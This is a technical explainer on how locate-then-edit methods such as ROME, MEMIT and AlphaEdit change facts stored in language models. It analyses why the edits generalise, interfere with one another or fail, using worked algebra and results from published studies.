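The following numbers are illustrative. As in the earlier toy matrix, keys have two entries, and values have three, which stand for "Paris", "Rome" and "landmark". Take

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the tower's key, $W$ returns (3, 0, 1), which represents a landmark strongly associated with Paris. The new value is (0, 3, 1), so the shift is (−3, 3, 0). In this $C$, ordinary keys have a large first entry and a smaller second one, so a large first entry does little to identify a subject. The formula therefore uses $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 2)$, which gives the second entry eight times the weight of the first. The denominator is $0.25 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 4.25$.

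Suppose that a paraphrase naming the tower after a different opening has the key (1.2, 1.8). Its trigger strength is

$$a = \frac{0.25 \times 1.2 + 2 \times 1.8}{4.25} = \frac{3.9}{4.25} \approx 0.92$$

Suppose also that the word "Rome" in a reverse question has the key (2, 0). Its trigger strength is $0.5 / 4.25 \approx 0.12$. Without $C$, the trigger strength would be calculated from the raw keys and would be $2/5 = 0.4$.

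| Key | Trigger strength | Without $C$ | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Paraphrase (1.2, 1.8) | 0.92 | 0.96 | (2.7, 0.3, 0.9) | (−0.05, 3.05, 0.9) |
| "Rome" (2, 0) | 0.12 | 0.40 | (0, 2, 0) | (−0.35, 2.35, 0) |

The paraphrase gets nearly the whole edit and now returns Rome. The key at "Rome" overlaps with the tower's key only in the entry that is large for most text. $C$ discounts that overlap, so the value at "Rome" barely changes.

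### Why the Louvre stays in Paris and the Colosseum stays in the answer

The model still places the Louvre in Paris after the edit if the key at "Louvre" has a trigger strength near zero. The reverse prompt "The most famous tower in Rome is the" doesn't name the tower, so the trigger strengths of its keys are also small and the layer's output barely changes. Small values of $a(k)$ therefore explain both the edit's good locality and its failure on reverse questions. Raising the trigger strength at "Rome" would push the same shift into every sentence that mentions the city.

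Raising it would not help much anyway, because ROME chose $v_*$ to make the model say "Rome". In the example, the shift lowers "Paris" and raises "Rome", and no multiple of it makes the words "Eiffel Tower" more likely. A correct reverse answer needs a key taken at "Rome" and a value that leads to the tower's name. Meng and colleagues call ROME's edits directional and say that changing a statement and its converse takes two edits. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, attribute the limit to the mask that hides later tokens.

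Hu and colleagues measured trigger strengths between 128 CounterFact subjects at every layer of 11 models, including GPT-J and Llama-3. The values clustered around zero in every model, and more tightly in larger ones. But in the first layer of GPT-J, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a trigger strength of 1.00, so an edit there to Mayakovsky's native language would also change Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also scored 1.00.

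Hu and colleagues explain such pairs by their related meanings. But the subjects in each pair also end in the same letters or digits, and the first layer's key has passed through only one round of attention, so shared spelling may be enough to explain them. ROME edits later layers, where the state at the last token has gathered more of the name. These measurements compare subjects with one another, so they are more relevant to locality than to reverse questions.

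### What the formula achieves in practice

ROME does well on the CounterFact tests that name the subject. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that pass, judged by comparing the probabilities of the new and old objects.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
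| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement also installs it, but nothing in that procedure limits the effect on other keys, and GPT-J then gets nine in ten neighbouring facts wrong. ROME lowers GPT-J's accuracy on those facts by about four points. Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare text generated after ROME with text generated after a constrained form of fine-tuning. The volunteers found the ROME text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

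The code that produced these scores did not quite follow the formula. Researchers had noticed that a single ROME edit sometimes wrecked a model, which then repeated one word endlessly. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to the keys. The published code used the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and the key from the bare edit prompt, $k_o$, in others:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_o}$$

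The algebra suggests why mixing the keys can make an update enormous. The correct formula divides by the squared length of one whitened key, which is always positive, while the mixed version divides by the overlap between two different vectors, which can come close to zero. Gupta and colleagues saw a separate cluster of very large updates with the original code, and the cluster disappeared when they used the averaged key throughout.

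For single edits to GPT-J, the corrected version raised generalisation from 96.3 to 99.1 and locality from 75.8 to 80.6. The difference was much larger after 5,000 edits in a row, when efficacy was 62.4 per cent with the original code and 97.9 with the corrected code. Locality still fell to 59.5 with the corrected code, so the correction slows the damage from repeated editing but doesn't stop it.

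### Many edits at once: MEMIT

Hu and colleagues show that after $n$ edits, the value returned for an unrelated key has moved by the sum of all $n$ shifts, each multiplied by that key's trigger strength for the edit. Even if every term is tiny, thousands of them can together change a fact that nobody meant to edit.

MEMIT installs a whole batch of facts in one calculation. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop ROME's exact constraint and minimise the error on old and new pairs together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ holds the difference between each new value and the old one, and $C_0$ is a scaled version of the same second-moment matrix, the update is

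$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two solutions of one objective, one with a strict condition on the new fact and one with a soft condition. For a single edit, the MEMIT formula reduces to a trigger strength of

$$a(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k}{1 + k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*}$$

The numerator has the same form as ROME's, but the denominator has an extra 1, so even the edited key gets slightly less than the full shift. In the worked example, if $C_0$ equals $C$, the tower's key would get $4.25/5.25$, or about 0.81, of the full shift.

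MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state that the last subject token should have after layer 8. It then edits the layers from the lowest up, recomputing the keys after each one. Each layer supplies an equal share of the remaining difference between the current hidden state and the target. With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.9 per cent efficacy, 88.6 generalisation and 73.7 locality. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, scored about 50 on all three, although the fault in its code probably accounts for part of the gap.

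MEMIT still takes the key from the last subject token, averaged over random openings, in each edited layer. Meng and colleagues therefore list the same limit for MEMIT as for ROME: "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" have to be edited separately.

### Writing where ordinary keys do not reach: AlphaEdit

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so each new fact can still disturb the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this. It takes keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts as a sample of what the model should preserve, then looks for directions in which these keys have almost no component. These directions make up the null space of the sample. An update confined to them adds almost nothing to the output for any key in the sample.

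In practice no direction is perfectly empty, so Fang and colleagues keep those where the sample's second-moment matrix has an eigenvalue, a measure of the keys' total squared extent, below 0.01. A matrix $P$ projects any vector onto the directions that remain. For one edit to a fresh model, their update gives a trigger strength of

$$a(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}P\,k}{1 + k_*^{\top}P\,k_*}$$

AlphaEdit uses $P$ where ROME uses $C^{-1}$. ROME gives less weight to overlap in directions that ordinary keys use heavily, and AlphaEdit removes that overlap entirely. AlphaEdit therefore needs some directions that ordinary keys barely use. In the worked example, ordinary keys use both directions, so $P$ would be zero and AlphaEdit could not make the edit. Real keys have thousands of entries and leave some directions nearly empty.

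After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent for efficacy and 94.2 for generalisation on CounterFact, compared with 65.7 and 64.7 for MEMIT. Its locality was 67.9, against 51.6 for MEMIT, but the unedited model scored 89.5, so editing still damaged a good deal of neighbouring knowledge. AlphaEdit's proof that old facts stay unchanged covers only the sampled keys and exactly empty directions, and the neighbouring subjects in the test do not perfectly meet either condition.

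AlphaEdit's projection makes the edit less useful for reverse questions. AlphaEdit takes its keys from the subject, as MEMIT does. In a question about Rome's towers, the key at "Rome" comes from the kind of ordinary text that the projection protects, so its trigger strength should be even closer to zero.

### A tower in two cities

When Thibodeau tested the Eiffel Tower edit by hand in 2022, mostly on GPT-2, the edited model placed the tower in either Rome or Paris, depending on the wording of the prompt. Some readers had concluded from the scores in the ROME paper that the edit revised the model's whole picture of the tower. The model did write fluently about the tower's Roman surroundings as long as the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". But a prompt about a famous tower in Rome produced the Colosseum, as it might have without the edit, and a prompt about Paris still produced the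 Eiffel Tower.

Thibodeau got the same outcome with many other inverted facts, but did not report success rates, and GPT-2 makes mistakes about landmarks even without editing. Still, the formula predicts this pattern. The keys at "Rome" and "Paris" hardly trigger the edit, so the model answers both prompts from entries that ROME did not change.

In another of these tests, some names triggered the edit only partly. Thibodeau edited the model to say that cheese comes from cow's dung instead of cow's milk. The answer for the French word "fromage" stayed the same. For "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda", "milk" became less probable, though the new answer did not overtake it. Names with keys near that of "cheese" receive part of the shift, whether or not the person editing wants it. Because ROME's effect depends on this overlap between keys, the edit changed neither the whole concept of cheese, which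 would include "fromage", nor only the word "cheese", which would leave "cheddar" unaffected.

Thibodeau also cites an example from another project, which had edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Given the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome". The edited value sits at "Louvre", and attention at the end of the prompt retrieved it even though the second sentence was about Obama. The key at "Obama" should have little to do with this. ROME seems to write a much stronger signal than an ordinary fact produces.

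### Overwritten or bypassed

ROME fully replaces the old value for one key in one layer, since $W'k_* = v_*$. But a model draws on many layers when it recalls a fact, so the old location could survive in the others, outweighed by the new signal.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to undo edits without knowing what they were. They made thousands of separate ROME edits and trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix. A zero in the mask deletes the weight at that position. Training rewarded the mask if the model again ranked the old object above the new one and if its predictions stayed close to those of the unedited model. It penalised the mask for deleting more than about a tenth of the weights. The same mask had to work for 3,000 edits covering ten relations.

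Holmov and colleagues then applied the mask to edits of 1,700 facts that they had not used to train it. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts together, trained the mask on one of the edited layers and tested it on 1,000 other facts.

| Editor and model | Weights deleted | Old object ahead of new | Same top word as unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
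| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the old object was ahead in at most 7 per cent of cases. The mask is the same for every fact, so it can't contain the answers to 1,700 questions it was never trained on, and those answers must still be in the edited model. The mask also reversed 77 per cent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama for ten relations that were not in its training data.

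Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's MLP and attention add to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, about a 35-fold increase. Attention in later layers then added far more than usual to the new answer, while later MLP layers changed little. The model gave its answer an average probability of 0.045 for the original facts and 0.87 for the edited ones. In Llama, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, and the extra attention came later, in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the extra attention in both models. On this account, an edit to one layer can override a fact spread over many because later attention draws on the edit so heavily. This fits the finding of Hase and colleagues that edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little of the fact.

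In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, so ROME had to insert new facts without those weights. Its success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, and the fall was similar across relations. They conclude that edits need these weights.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. More than a third of the edits still succeeded with the weights deleted, and part of the fall may reflect general damage to the layer. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 17.8 in the original GPT-2 XL, 44.5 after a ROME edit and 25.7 with the mask applied, so the mask repairs much of the damage but not all of it. It is also unclear what the deleted weights do. The edit had changed them only about a tenth as much as the average weight in the matrix, so the mask does not simply subtract the update. The deletions are concentrated in a few of the layer's output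 dimensions, which suggests that the mask blocks the strong signal from leaving the layer through those dimensions. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or editors such as MEND.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reach a similar result with no training. They reasoned that a large rank-one update should stand out in the edited matrix. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, and in GPT-2 XL the largest piece after a ROME edit pointed in almost the same direction as the update (cosine similarity 0.98). They deleted the largest pieces and checked whether the model's next word matched its prediction before the edit.

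In GPT-2 XL, removing one piece of the update restored the original answer in 87 per cent of 310 cases, and removing eleven restored it in 94.5 per cent. The method worked less well in newer models. In Llama-3 8B, where the update is spread over several pieces, removing one restored the answer in only 5 per cent of cases, and the best result was 80 per cent, with fifteen removed. Qwen2.5 7B reached 63 per cent and still gave the edited answer in about a quarter of cases. Youssef and colleagues also report that the method extends to MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. Neither their deletions nor the mask used any information about the original facts, yet the old answers came back in most cases.

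## Other questions about the edited subject: the Marco Reus edit

Marco Reus is a German footballer who spent most of his career at Borussia Dortmund. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a ROME edit that changes his citizenship to British. The edited model also gives British answers about his wife and his other relationships, and in their illustration it names Manchester United as his club. They also found that after an edit that made Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, GPT-2 XL named Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona.

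The edit to Messi was meant to change only his language, although the answer about him is somewhat reasonable because most footballers who grew up speaking Chinese play in China. Changing Reus's citizenship should not change who his wife is.

### One key for every question about Reus

Compare "Marco Reus is a citizen of" with "Marco Reus is married to". The two prompts are identical up to "Reus", and the mask hides everything after it, so the key at "Reus" is identical too. If the first prompt triggers the edit with a strength of 1, so does the second, and the edited layer returns the value that makes the model answer "Britain". (In diffusion models, as Guo and colleagues point out, every token of the name can attend to the relation.)

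Only the later layers can distinguish the two questions, and ROME does little to make this easier because its search for the new value never includes a question about Reus's wife. Chughtai and colleagues also found that some attention heads promote whatever information they read from the subject, regardless of the question, so a strong signal for Britain will reach the end of any prompt about Reus.

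If a prompt puts the relation first, as in "The wife of Marco Reus is", the key at "Reus" could depend on "wife". But ROME averages its key over random openings, so the key represents the name and no particular question. In an example from *Precise Localization of Memories*, submitted to ICLR 2025, an edit changes the next host city of the Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, and the edited model then also names Los Angeles as the previous host city. The word "previous" comes before "Olympic Games", so it could have affected the key, but evidently it changed the key too little to prevent the error.

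Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding questions about other relations of each edited subject to CounterFact. They chose questions that the unedited model answered correctly, and counted a success if the original answer was still more probable than the edit's new object. ROME passed 41.1 per cent of these tests in GPT-2 XL, 48.5 per cent in GPT-J and 53.6 per cent in Llama-2 7B. The true damage is probably greater, because the rule compares only those two answers. The Shanghai Shenhua answer would pass as long as "FC Barcelona" remained more probable than "Chinese".

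The edited model may also give the new object as the answer to questions that mention the subject but ask about something else. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model may wrongly answer "Steve Jobs" to "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?" *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reports that ROME edits raised the average probability of the new object on such questions from 0.27 per cent to 41.03 per cent.

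### Writing the edit after the relation

Since the key at "Reus" can't contain the relation, Liu and colleagues moved the edit to a position whose key can. They repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring states at the last relation token, which ends the prompt, recovered 2.23 percentage points of the answer's probability on average. Restoring states at any other position recovered at most 0.06 points. The state at the last relation token gathers words associated with the relation up to about layer 36 of 48.

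Their editor, RETS, therefore writes at the last relation token in layer 36, where attention has already brought in information about the subject. The new key has the opposite weakness. It mostly represents "is a citizen of", so other people's citizenship triggers the edit as well. To counter this, RETS collects keys $K_r$ from prompts with the same relation and different subjects, and adds them to the matrix of keys that the edit should avoid. The trigger strength becomes

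$$a(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}(C + K_rK_r^{\top})^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}(C + K_rK_r^{\top})^{-1}k_*}$$

which gives little weight to whatever those prompts have in common and more to what sets Reus apart. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in GPT-2 XL.

| Editor | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects | Other relations of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
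| RETS without the extra keys | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |

RETS nearly doubles the score on the subject's other relations, but it loses 25 points on paraphrases and its text is less fluent. Averaged over four scores, it does slightly better than ROME in GPT-2 XL and slightly worse in GPT-J, so it mostly replaces errors on other relations with errors on paraphrases.

*Precise Localization of Memories* ranks individual key-value pairs in the MLP layers by how much each contributes to the old answer at the end of the prompt, and changes only the values of the highest-ranked ones. On questions that nearly all asked about a different relation of the same subject, GPT-J gave the same answer as before the edit in 84.2 per cent of cases, against 37.4 for ROME and 53.2 for MEMIT. This editor made the model's text less fluent too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling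 Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, still edit at the subject but try to separate the attributes mixed together in its state. They report that this protects the subject's other facts much better than earlier editors do. In 2026, Ye and colleagues still describe locate-then-edit methods as particularly prone to overfitting to the subject.

### Attention drift

An edited name can also disturb questions about other things, as in Thibodeau's example of the Louvre and Barack Obama. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 1,683 facts. In one test, the question is about another relation of the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. In the other, the edited statement comes before a question about a neighbour, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located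 in".

To find which part of the model carried the error, they first ran the edited model, recorded its internal outputs, and copied some of them into the unedited model. Copying MLP outputs from six layers around the edit lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.59 points, out of a total drop of 5.26. This was expected, because the edit is there. Copying attention outputs from the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 3.74 points.

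They then compared attention weights before and after the edit. The wrong answer was more probable when the last position's attention had shifted more, with a correlation of 0.49 on the neighbour test and 0.62 on the other-relation test. The most informative shift was in the heads that now attended far more strongly to the last subject token, which Wang and colleagues call attention drift. Putting the original attention weights back into ten consecutive layers of the edited model cut the probability of the wrong answer by 54.0 per cent on one test and 89.6 per cent on the other. Attention drift is therefore a cause of the errors.

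The remedy adds a penalty to the search for the new value. The penalty applies to any head that attends to the last subject token more than any head in that layer did before the edit, and it pulls that head's attention weights back towards their original pattern. It doesn't change the key, so the edit triggers as often as it would without the penalty, but the new value attracts less attention.

| Model and editor | Paraphrases | Other relations | Neighbour after the edited statement |
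|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 17.7 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.6 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME with the penalty | 96.4 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, unedited | 9.5 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, ROME | 99.5 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, ROME with the penalty | 96.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |

The penalty lowers the score on paraphrases by about three points and recovers much of the loss on neighbours. It recovers much less of the loss on other relations, where GPT-J still passes only about a third as many tests as it did before editing. We would expect this if a value that favours New York is present at "Tower" for every question.

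Liu and colleagues scored ROME in GPT-J by the same rule and got 48.5 per cent on other relations, while Wang and colleagues got 11.9 per cent. The size of the problem depends heavily on which other questions one asks. The standard scores don't detect it in either case because, as Wang and colleagues note, an editor can do well on them by recognising the subject and predicting the new object, whatever the relation.

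### Two edits to LeBron James

If every question about a subject shares one key, two edits to that subject interfere with each other. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the basketball player LeBron James. One edit moves him from the Lakers to the Warriors, and another changes his citizenship from the United States to England. After both edits, the model gives England as his country but names Phoenix as his team.

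The algebra shows why. If ROME makes the edits one after the other, the second sets the output for James's key to exactly $v_2$, and the output that the first edit installed is gone. The Warriors survive only if $v_2$ happens to favour them as well, and the search for $v_2$ does not reward that. If MEMIT makes both edits in one batch, the same key $k$ appears twice among the new keys, with two different shifts $r_1$ and $r_2$. Its formula then moves the output for that key by

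$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1+2q}\,(r_1 + r_2), \qquad q = k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$$

For large $q$ this is the average of the two shifts, so each fact gets about half the shift it needs. With $q = 4.25$, as in the worked example, each shift has 0.45 of its full strength, compared with 0.81 for a single edit.

CounterFact hardly tests multiple edits to the same subject, because it averages 1.1 edits per subject. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark, S2RKE, with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. They tried six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, and compared edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT that also accounts for attention when computing the new value, scored much lower when the subject was the same. Fine-tuning and MEND hardly changed, though they were weaker editors to begin with, so their scores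 had less room to fall.

Duan and colleagues checked whether the key was responsible by making pairs of edits to GPT-J with MEMIT and comparing the two keys in each pair. When the edits shared a subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects did not change with the number of edits per subject.

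One fix is to search for a single value that satisfies all the new facts about a subject at once. MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT, does this, and it works as long as the prompt has the same form as the edit.

### Edits that fail although the prompt names the subject

Besides affecting answers it shouldn't, the edit can fail to take effect even when the prompt contains the subject's name, because the key at the last subject token depends on all the tokens before it.

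Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, studied edits such as one that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica. In Llama-2, they compared each original subject's key with its key after they rephrased the name (for example, as "Republic of Slovenia"), shuffled the name's tokens, or put 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt. They measured similarity by the overlap in the numerator of the trigger strength, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Rephrasing or shuffling the name generally lowered the score below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. With the unrelated text, scores ranged between 0.2 and 0.9.

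| Editor, Llama-2 7B | Original prompt | Rephrased name | Shuffled name | Long text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 |

The table gives the percentage of edits that succeed. The results for shuffled names should count for little, because it may be sensible for a model not to apply an edit to a scrambled name. The other columns show that an edit often works when its trigger matches only partly. ROME's success rate falls by only ten percentage points after long unrelated text, although the key may have lost half its overlap or more. Evidently, the new value can still determine the answer at reduced strength.

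Text related to the fact does more harm. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduces CHED, a benchmark whose prompts open with text containing words that Wikidata links directly to the edited fact. Editing methods that score well on the usual tests often fail on CHED.

Chatbot users nearly always put words before the subject, because they ask questions and give instructions. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), four of whom worked on the Reus study, later addressed this problem in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*. They edited several facts per subject in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT-Merge. The model recalled the facts when the prompt had the same form as the edit, but often failed when a user instruction asked for them.

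The keys had hardly moved. Between the statement, the question and the instruction, their cosine similarity was 0.88 to 0.92, while keys of different subjects scored around 0.04. Liu and colleagues therefore measured two other quantities. One is how much random noise the new value can absorb before the model's accuracy on the edit prompt drops below 90 per cent. This tolerance was 92.9 for a value that carries one fact and only 23.3 for a value that carries several. The other is how far the update's output moves when the wording changes,

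$$D = \|\Delta W(\tilde{k} - k_o)\|$$

where $k_o$ is the key from the edited statement and $\tilde{k}$ the key from the reworded prompt. On average $D$ was 26.1, more than the value can tolerate.

They attribute the size of this movement to the matrix $C$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ stretches the directions in which ordinary keys vary little, so an instruction that shifts the key slightly in one of them moves the output a long way. When they replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, $D$ fell to 17.4. The margin between 26.1 and 23.3 is narrow, and both are averages, so this explains a general tendency but not every failure.

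Their editor, RoSE, makes that replacement and also searches for the value over several wordings of each fact. On S2RKE with instruction-style prompts, RoSE scored 86.7 for efficacy and 63.8 for generalisation in Qwen, against 75.5 and 52.8 for MEMIT-Merge and 50.5 and 44.7 for MEMIT. Its locality was 63.3, against 64.3 in the unedited model. Removing either component lowered the scores, so the matrix accounts for only part of the gain. RoSE also needs all the facts about a subject in one batch, so it can't be used when facts change one at a time.

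### When the old answer returns

An edited model can go back to the original fact in some contexts. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used ROME to change the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in Llama-3 8B Instruct. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump. When they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front of the same words, it answered Biden. They call such edits superficial.

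They tested three kinds of opening text: a question like this one, the old object repeated, and the Wikipedia summary of the old object. For two of them, the table shows how often the model gave the old answer again, next to each editor's locality score on the same cases.

| Editor | Locality | Old answer after summary | Locality | Old answer after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85.1 | 55.0 | 84.8 | 61.7 |
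| MEMIT | 86.1 | 52.8 | 87.2 | 40.2 |
| PMET | 90.0 | 70.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 89.0 | 72.5 | 92.2 | 68.2 |

PMET and AlphaEdit protect neighbouring facts best, but the old answer returns most often after their edits. When the text came after the question, the rates were between 34 and 40 per cent for all four methods, and this pattern disappeared. Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which an opening text had brought the old answer back, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary edits fail.

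To find the cause, Xie and colleagues swapped hidden states between a run with the opening text and a run without it. The state at the last subject token mattered in early layers. With the opening text present, the new answer built up more slowly at that token, in about layers 5 to 15, but it still ranked above the old answer. This is probably because the opening text shifts the key and so triggers the edit more weakly. The state at the last position mattered in late layers, where certain attention heads brought in the old answer. When they switched off the most prominent of these heads, the old answer's probability after a ROME edit fell from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and the new answer's rose from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent.

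They conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. This fits the evidence from Holmov and colleagues that edits leave the old fact in the model. But all three openings contain the old object's name, and a head that only copies names from earlier text would have the same effect. Either way, the edit fails because the signal from the subject's key is weaker and the competing signal is stronger.

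### How broad a key can be

One might try to rescue weakly triggered edits by making the new value larger. Yan and colleagues work out why this doesn't help. Write $\beta = k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$ for the overlap between a key $k$ and the edited key. If the edited layer reaches the prediction through a single attention layer, which is a simplification, the edit takes effect for a reworded prompt only if

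$$\beta \ge \frac{A}{\|v_*\|}$$

and leaves an unrelated prompt alone if

$$|\beta| \le \frac{B}{\|v_*\|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on how strongly the model prefers its original answers. Doubling the length of $v_*$ halves both limits. More rewordings then trigger the edit, and so do more unrelated prompts. The edit can satisfy both conditions only if the keys themselves keep rewordings and unrelated prompts apart.

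Text about one subject can produce a key close to another subject's. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. One of the closest to Michael Jordan's came from a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe". Hu and colleagues found that most pairs of subjects hardly overlap, which is consistent with this result because Yan and colleagues looked for the worst cases. But a model in use processes so much text that it will encounter some of these cases.

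They also trained a small module that moves the keys of rephrased names towards the edited key, with a gate that controls which tokens it acts on. With ROME, success on rephrased names not seen in the module's training rose from 62.6 to 75.5 per cent, and locality fell from 96.1 to 94.6.

Dropping $C$ raises the same problem. In the worked example on the Eiffel Tower, dropping it more than tripled the trigger strength at the word "Rome". RoSE could drop $C$ without this problem on S2RKE because the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular there, but the keys of ordinary words may not be.

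The prompts "Marco Reus is married to" and "Marco Reus is a citizen of" have exactly the same overlap with the edited key. Any edit written at his name that acts on the citizenship prompt therefore also acts on the marriage prompt, whatever matrix or value length is chosen.

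## Questions that describe the subject without naming it

Thibodeau also tried prompts that identify an edited subject by a description. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model answered "English" when the prompt contained her name, but still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by a film she had appeared in. Another edit set the object of a fact about Jeff Bezos to "French". The model always gave that answer when the prompt named him, but not reliably when the prompt called him the "founder of Amazon" instead. Thibodeau tried only a few examples and warned that the results varied with the wording.

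An edit to one name carries over to another only if their keys are close, as when the edit to "cheese" affected "cheddar" but not "fromage". When a prompt describes the subject instead of naming it, the model must also work out whom or what is meant. The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his wife. Researchers call this a two-hop or two-step question and Lennon its implicit subject, or bridge entity. An edit that gives Lennon a different wife can change the answer only if the model, while processing the prompt, produces a vector close to the key that the editor took from his name.

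### The implicit subject appears late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to find when "John Lennon" appears inside the network. They built 82,020 two-step questions from the database Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer from a partial prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is". To find out what a hidden state represents, they copied it into a separate prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and had the model write a description for it.

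In six Llama and Pythia models, the implicit subject could be read from the state at the last token of "Imagine" in 41 to 78 per cent of cases. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the subject became readable there at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and the final answer became readable at the last position of the prompt at about layer 13 or 14. When the model knew both facts but got the two-step question wrong, the subject became readable at about layer 12 and the answer at about layer 17.

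This suggested that the model sometimes works out the implicit subject only after it has passed the layers that could have looked up the second fact. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs and only one had to work, so the result shows that the model could access the knowledge, but it doesn't provide a practical fix.

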